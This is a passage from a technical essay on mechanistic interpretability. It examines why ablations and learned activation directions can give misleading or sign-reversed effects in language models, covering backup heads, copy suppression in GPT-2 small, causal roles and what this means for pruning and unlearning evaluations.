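Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If the activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

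Suppose two numbers in an activation both rise by 1 between two prompts, and the output has a slope of +3 with respect to the first and −2 with respect to the second. Patching both raises the output by 1, but patching only the first raises it by 3. Patching along the most effective single direction raises it by about 3.05, and patching along the direction at right angles to that one lowers it by about 2.05. Patching the same activation can therefore raise or lower the output depending on the direction, and a researcher who trains a direction to have the largest effect will find the one that raises it by about 3.05.

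Distributed alignment search (DAS) often trains a direction with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more likely. In a movie-review task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a direction trained this way to edit the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input. They report this result across fourteen models.

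Cross-entropy training also produced effects at locations where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. A strong result from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence about the component unless the researcher also reports the effect of patching the whole activation there, which involves no training.

### Edits that carried through

Oskin had more success with an edit that adds a new behavior. In his main 12-layer model, he chose two unrelated tokens, A and B, and tried to make the model predict B after A. He used the MLP neuron with the lowest activation on ordinary text. Without gradient descent, he set its input weights to respond to the layer's typical state when the current token is A, and its output weights to raise the logit of B.

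Where A appeared, B rose from rank 578 to rank 1 in the model's predictions. Elsewhere, B's rank barely changed, from 778 to 782. The loss on held-out text rose from 3.173 to 3.181, or 0.25%. Oskin also tried a version that used a channel of an attention head, which brought B to rank 1 but raised the loss by about 10%.

These results are for edits at a well-chosen strength. In Oskin's stricter test, B had to reach the top ten after A without becoming more likely elsewhere, and the loss had to rise by less than 10%. Only 32% of the neuron edits and 10% of the attention-channel edits passed. The task was also easier than correcting a fact, because the edit didn't have to displace an existing answer or work for paraphrases.

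This success is compatible with causal tracing's failure to guide fact edits. Oskin needed to know the layer's input when A appears and how the output weights decode B, and he could get both from the model itself. He didn't need to find where the model stored the association between A and B, because the model didn't have one.

The layer of an edit matters because later layers change what the edit adds. Oskin added small vectors to the residual stream at different depths and compared them with the resulting change at the end of the network. For vectors added before layer 2, the cosine similarity was about 0.11. For vectors added before layer 11, it was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of vector. Early edits also spread more to other token positions. The change at unedited positions was 40% as large as at edited ones for edits at layer 0, and 4% as large for edits at layer 11.

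However, a vector can survive well without affecting the answer. Random directions survived best, because the model had no components built to respond to them. Oskin wrote vectors at layer 8 and added a neuron at layer 10 that could read them and promote an unrelated token. The vector alone multiplied the token's score by 1.1 and the neuron alone had no effect, but together they multiplied it by 3.5. An edit's effect on the output therefore depends on whether a later component reads it.

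That can make an edit's effect predictable when we know which later component reads it. In another test, Oskin wrote a vector at layer 8 that matched the input weights of an existing layer 10 neuron, whose output weights promote the token "around". The token rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32, but only from 981 to 869 when that neuron's output was switched off. Across twelve neurons, chosen because their output weights clearly favour a single token, an average of 86% of the effect passed through the intended neuron.

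## What may be concluded from a sign reversal?

Oskin's best edits did what he planned because he knew which later neuron would read them. Someone who finds a sign reversal rarely knows that much. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and zeroing the head raises that logit by 0.2. A later component may have over-compensated, zero may be a value the head never takes, or a rival token's logit may have risen by more than 0.2. These explanations lead to different conclusions about the head, and a single ablation can't distinguish them.

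### Five explanations of the same observation

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric is misleading | The correct token's logit rises but its lead over the strongest rival falls | Remeasure with the margin, with the normalisation scale free and then fixed |
| The edit created an unnatural activation | The reversal appears at zero or at extreme doses, but not within the component's normal range | Change the replacement value and vary the dose |
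| A later component over-compensates | The reversal remains at natural doses and disappears when that later component can't respond | Freeze the later component, or ablate it as well |
| One output slot gains at the expense of others | The edited slot improves and other slots get worse | Record every slot, use a matched control edit, and block the edited slot's influence on the others |
| The average mixes inputs with opposite signs | Local and global effects agree on most inputs, or disagree only in one group | Count the sign combinations input by input |

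Remeasuring and counting should come first, because they usually need only the logits from runs the researcher has already done. The other tests need new runs, and some are easy to misread.

If a researcher freezes every later component and the final normalisation, the total effect equals the direct effect by definition. The sign reversal then disappears whatever caused it, even if the cause was an unnatural activation that disrupted the later layers. The researcher would learn more by freezing a few named components and comparing the result with that of freezing other sets of the same size.

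Gong and colleagues ran this comparison after removing the name movers from GPT-2 small. Freezing the eight heads that their method had selected lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads (with an uncertainty of 0.37) and only 0.03 for the eight heads with the largest ablation effects after the removal. Freezing a head changes nothing if the head was already writing the output it is frozen to, so this test can miss a head that matters a great deal.

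Ablating the suspected compensator is a useful second check. In the two-component example with k = 1.2, removing A raises the margin from 0.6 to 1. But removing A lowers the margin from 0.6 to −1.4 if B is frozen at −1.4, and from 2 to 0 if B is already deleted. The change in both of these cases is −2, which is A's direct effect.

In a real model, the two checks can disagree because ablating one compensator may strengthen another. McDougall and colleagues found this with the two copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small. L10H7 weakens the model's prediction of a token, which leaves less for L11H10 to suppress, so ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. This interaction explains up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss. Someone who ablated only L10H7 could therefore still see a reversal and wrongly rule out copy suppression as its cause.

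Joint ablation needs a control too, since damage to unrelated computation also lowers the margin. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with the eight heads they had selected, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the published backups. The two margins differed by 0.99, hardly better than the 1.24 for random heads. KL divergence over the full output distribution distinguished the selected heads from random ones more clearly, at 0.17 versus 0.47.

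Varying the dose helps show whether a sign reversal comes from an unnatural activation or from a response that exists in normal use. If a small step within the component's normal range already has the reversed sign, an extreme activation can't be the cause. But dosing one component can understate the response when another component carries the same signal. Three of the four models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* had two core neurons. Dosing both moved the later components more than dosing either one, and at low doses by more than the sum of the two separate responses. When only one neuron was dosed, the other continued to carry part of the signal.

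Some components have effects of both signs. L10H7, for example, worsens almost as many individual predictions as it improves, so neither sign alone describes it well. A useful next step is to find out what distinguishes the inputs it helps from those it harms.

### Copy suppression and the detector

According to the copy-suppression explanation, L10H7 should help where repeating an earlier word would be wrong and hurt where it would be right. In the name-finishing task, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so the head works against it. McDougall and colleagues say this is why studies of narrow tasks kept finding "negative heads" that favoured the wrong answer.

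On other text, the same operation should have the opposite effect. The title of McDougall, Conmy and Rushing's blog post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, gives an example. With L10H7 ablated, GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war". The proposed operation thus predicts the sign of the ablation's effect on both kinds of text, whereas the ablation result on one kind could not predict the sign on the other.

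The evidence for this operation comes from ablation scores, the head's weights, and the stripped-down version of the head. Sharkey and colleagues list building a replacement part as one way to validate an explanation, and cite researchers who replaced a curve detector in an image model with handcrafted parts. The stripped-down head is a weaker version of that test because it still uses the original head's weights and attention.

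The claim is limited because copy suppression is weaker in the Pythia models that McDougall and colleagues examined, and because knowing what a head does doesn't prove that it caused a particular reversal. The best evidence of what caused a reversal is the freezing experiment by Gupta and colleagues in Pythia-1B.

More of the explanations remain possible for the detector result in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*. The sign counts make a pure averaging effect unlikely, at least in DINO, but the choice of score could still matter. An unnatural attention pattern could also be responsible, and Zhang and Zhang accept that their data are compatible with a destructive response to deletion. They did not freeze later components or block routes between queries, so over-compensation and competition between slots remain possible.

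The two detectors provide less independent support than two unrelated models would, because they belong to the same family, use the same type of image network and were run on the same selected images. Zhang and Zhang didn't vary the overlap thresholds that decided which images qualified, and they didn't break the effect down by attention head, object size or crowding.

They conclude only that the selected outputs are sensitive to deletion of the link, which is a fair reading. This sensitivity is reason enough not to judge a detector edit by one query's improvement, but it gives no reason to think that the link normally harms the edited query or protects the others.

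### Causal relevance and causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The paper argues that the same intervention effect can fit several roles, so researchers should state the operation they propose and use it to predict where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which should stay the same.

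Hu, Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The researchers attribute the difference to downstream circuits, which stop working normally when the region is suddenly silenced, even if the region doesn't perform their function. An experimenter who only silenced the region could easily conclude that the birds need it to sing.

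An ordinary ablation resembles the sudden silencing, since the later layers get an unfamiliar input and their weights have no chance to adapt. The closest equivalent of the permanent lesion would be to delete the component and then continue training. If the behaviour returned after very little training, much of its original impairment may have come from disruption to the later layers. If it took a lot of training, the model might have learned a new way to do the task, so the recovery would be weak evidence about how it did the task before.

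The comparison with birds isn't exact. The birds recovered over time, whereas a transformer's self-repair happens within one forward pass, with its weights fixed. The errors also go in opposite directions, since silencing the region exaggerated how much the birds depended on it, while ablating the name movers understates how much they contribute in the intact model.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues also describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When the experimenters silenced one side of a motor-planning area, they disrupted its activity, which returned to normal soon after the silencing ended. After they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Together, the results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. Neither experiment alone would have supported this conclusion, which is also a reason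 to ablate a component and its suspected backup both separately and together.

Even when an intervention changes the output in the expected direction, it can be poor evidence of a component's role. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B that signal which operation to perform on clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompts. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

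Quirke then patched the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But patching from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt. Without the control, the first result would have looked like evidence that the head carried the instruction to add.

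Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and most of these results lack formal error estimates. He doesn't claim that no component carries a transferable instruction. His method recovered states that carry one in other settings, including known task vectors and one of three small models trained for the purpose, so it can detect at least some such states.

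### Stating what the effect is an effect of

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. The claim "this head hurts the answer" would need to be made more specific, for example as the average change in the margin between two named tokens, over a specified set of prompts, when the head's output is replaced with its output on a matched prompt and all later components can respond. The direct effect on the same prompts is a different estimand, so the two can differ in sign without contradiction.

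Judea Pearl's three-level scheme from causal inference sorts claims into associational, interventional and counterfactual. An associational claim might be that an activation predicts refusal. An interventional claim would be that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, and a counterfactual claim would be that a particular response would have been a refusal if the activation had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next.

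Joshi and colleagues applied the scheme to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, they found wording that readers could take to claim more than the method supported. Their count depends on how they interpreted words such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. It therefore measures how often the language is ambiguous, not how often the findings are false.

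The warning about counterfactuals is less serious for a plain activation edit than for a claim about a concept. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network with and without the edit and measure the difference exactly. It is harder to show that the edit changed "honesty" or removed "the refusal signal", because it may have changed several other things too. Anyone claiming that a head is necessary also has to specify what the rest of the model, including any backup components, is allowed to do when that head is removed.

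### When usefulness is enough

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach to interpretability that doesn't need claims about roles. Joshi and colleagues discuss it as the main alternative to their own approach. On the pragmatic view, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would help with some larger goal, and judge a method more by the model's behaviour on those tasks than by whether it has identified the real mechanism.

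This is persuasive when the test closely matches the intended use. If cutting an attention link raised a detector's average precision on a large new set of images from the same cameras, an engineer could reasonably cut the link without knowing why that helped. Sharkey and colleagues also accept engineering usefulness as a form of validation, but they want fair comparisons with other methods on tasks that researchers haven't chosen to favor their own methods.

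Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. A defender of the pragmatic view could answer that these failures call for broader tests, not a theory of roles. The sign-steering experiment supports that answer, because testing the edit on correct solutions was enough to show that it broke them.

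No test covers every input, and knowing a component's role can suggest which inputs to add. For example, removing L10H7's contribution looks like an improvement when the model is tested only on the name-finishing task. Someone who knows that L10H7 suppresses copying would also test the edited model on text where a repeated word is wrong, and would soon find that it produces "love and love".

### Rankings, circuits, pruning and unlearning

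Rankings based only on the intact model can underrate both a component and its backup. Gong and colleagues' remedy is to compare each head's effect before and after removing the name movers. The remedy doesn't depend much on their particular score, since ranking heads by the change in AtP* score identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.941 for their own method.

These figures overstate how easy the search is, because only eight of the 141 candidate heads are backups. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557 for the new method and 0.098 for AtP* in the intact model. The new ranking is much better, but a researcher would still have to check its top candidates for false positives.

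Circuit discovery has the same difficulty. A circuit can reproduce the intact model's answers but respond differently from the model when heads are removed. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers from both the full model and a proposed circuit, then comparing how much the margin fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backup heads, and by 0.24 after they added the eight heads their method selected.

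Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the difference further, to 0.18. But removing those heads changed the output in a way that was much less like removing the published backups. A circuit can therefore match the size of one response while containing the wrong parts. On each of eight other models, heads chosen by Gong and colleagues' method completed circuits better than random heads did, but they beat the next most obvious candidates on only five.

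Engineers prune a network by deleting parts of it to make it smaller. When two components back each other up, ablating each one alone can make both look safe to remove. A positive effect is no more reliable as a guide, because its sign can depend on which components remain, as it does for L11H2 in GPT-2 small. Repeating the measurements after each round of deletions would catch many such cases, as long as the test text covers more than the task on which the component looked harmful.

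The consequences may be most serious for unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model. If an evaluator ablates the part of the model that used to hold the knowledge and the model's answers don't change, the knowledge may be gone, or later components may be able to rebuild it.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which covers models that run the same layers several times, shows how misleading a null result can be. In its main test, removing the direction for a concept in the prompt left the model Ouro with 71% of its original answers. When the direction was removed only in the second loop, Ouro kept all of its answers because the later loops reconstructed the direction. They couldn't reconstruct a wider deletion. Another model, Huginn, kept 17 of 28 answers whether the direction was removed throughout or only in the last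 stretch of computation.

A model's failure to give an answer doesn't prove that it has forgotten the answer either. Training could leave the knowledge in place and add a later component that suppresses the answer, much as L10H7 suppresses a repeated word. Ablating that component would bring the answer back. An evaluator should look for late components that lower the answer's logit, ablate them separately and together, and repeat the test with paraphrased questions. If the answer returns, the model had not lost the knowledge. Otherwise, the evaluator has ruled out only the kinds of suppression that these tests could detect.
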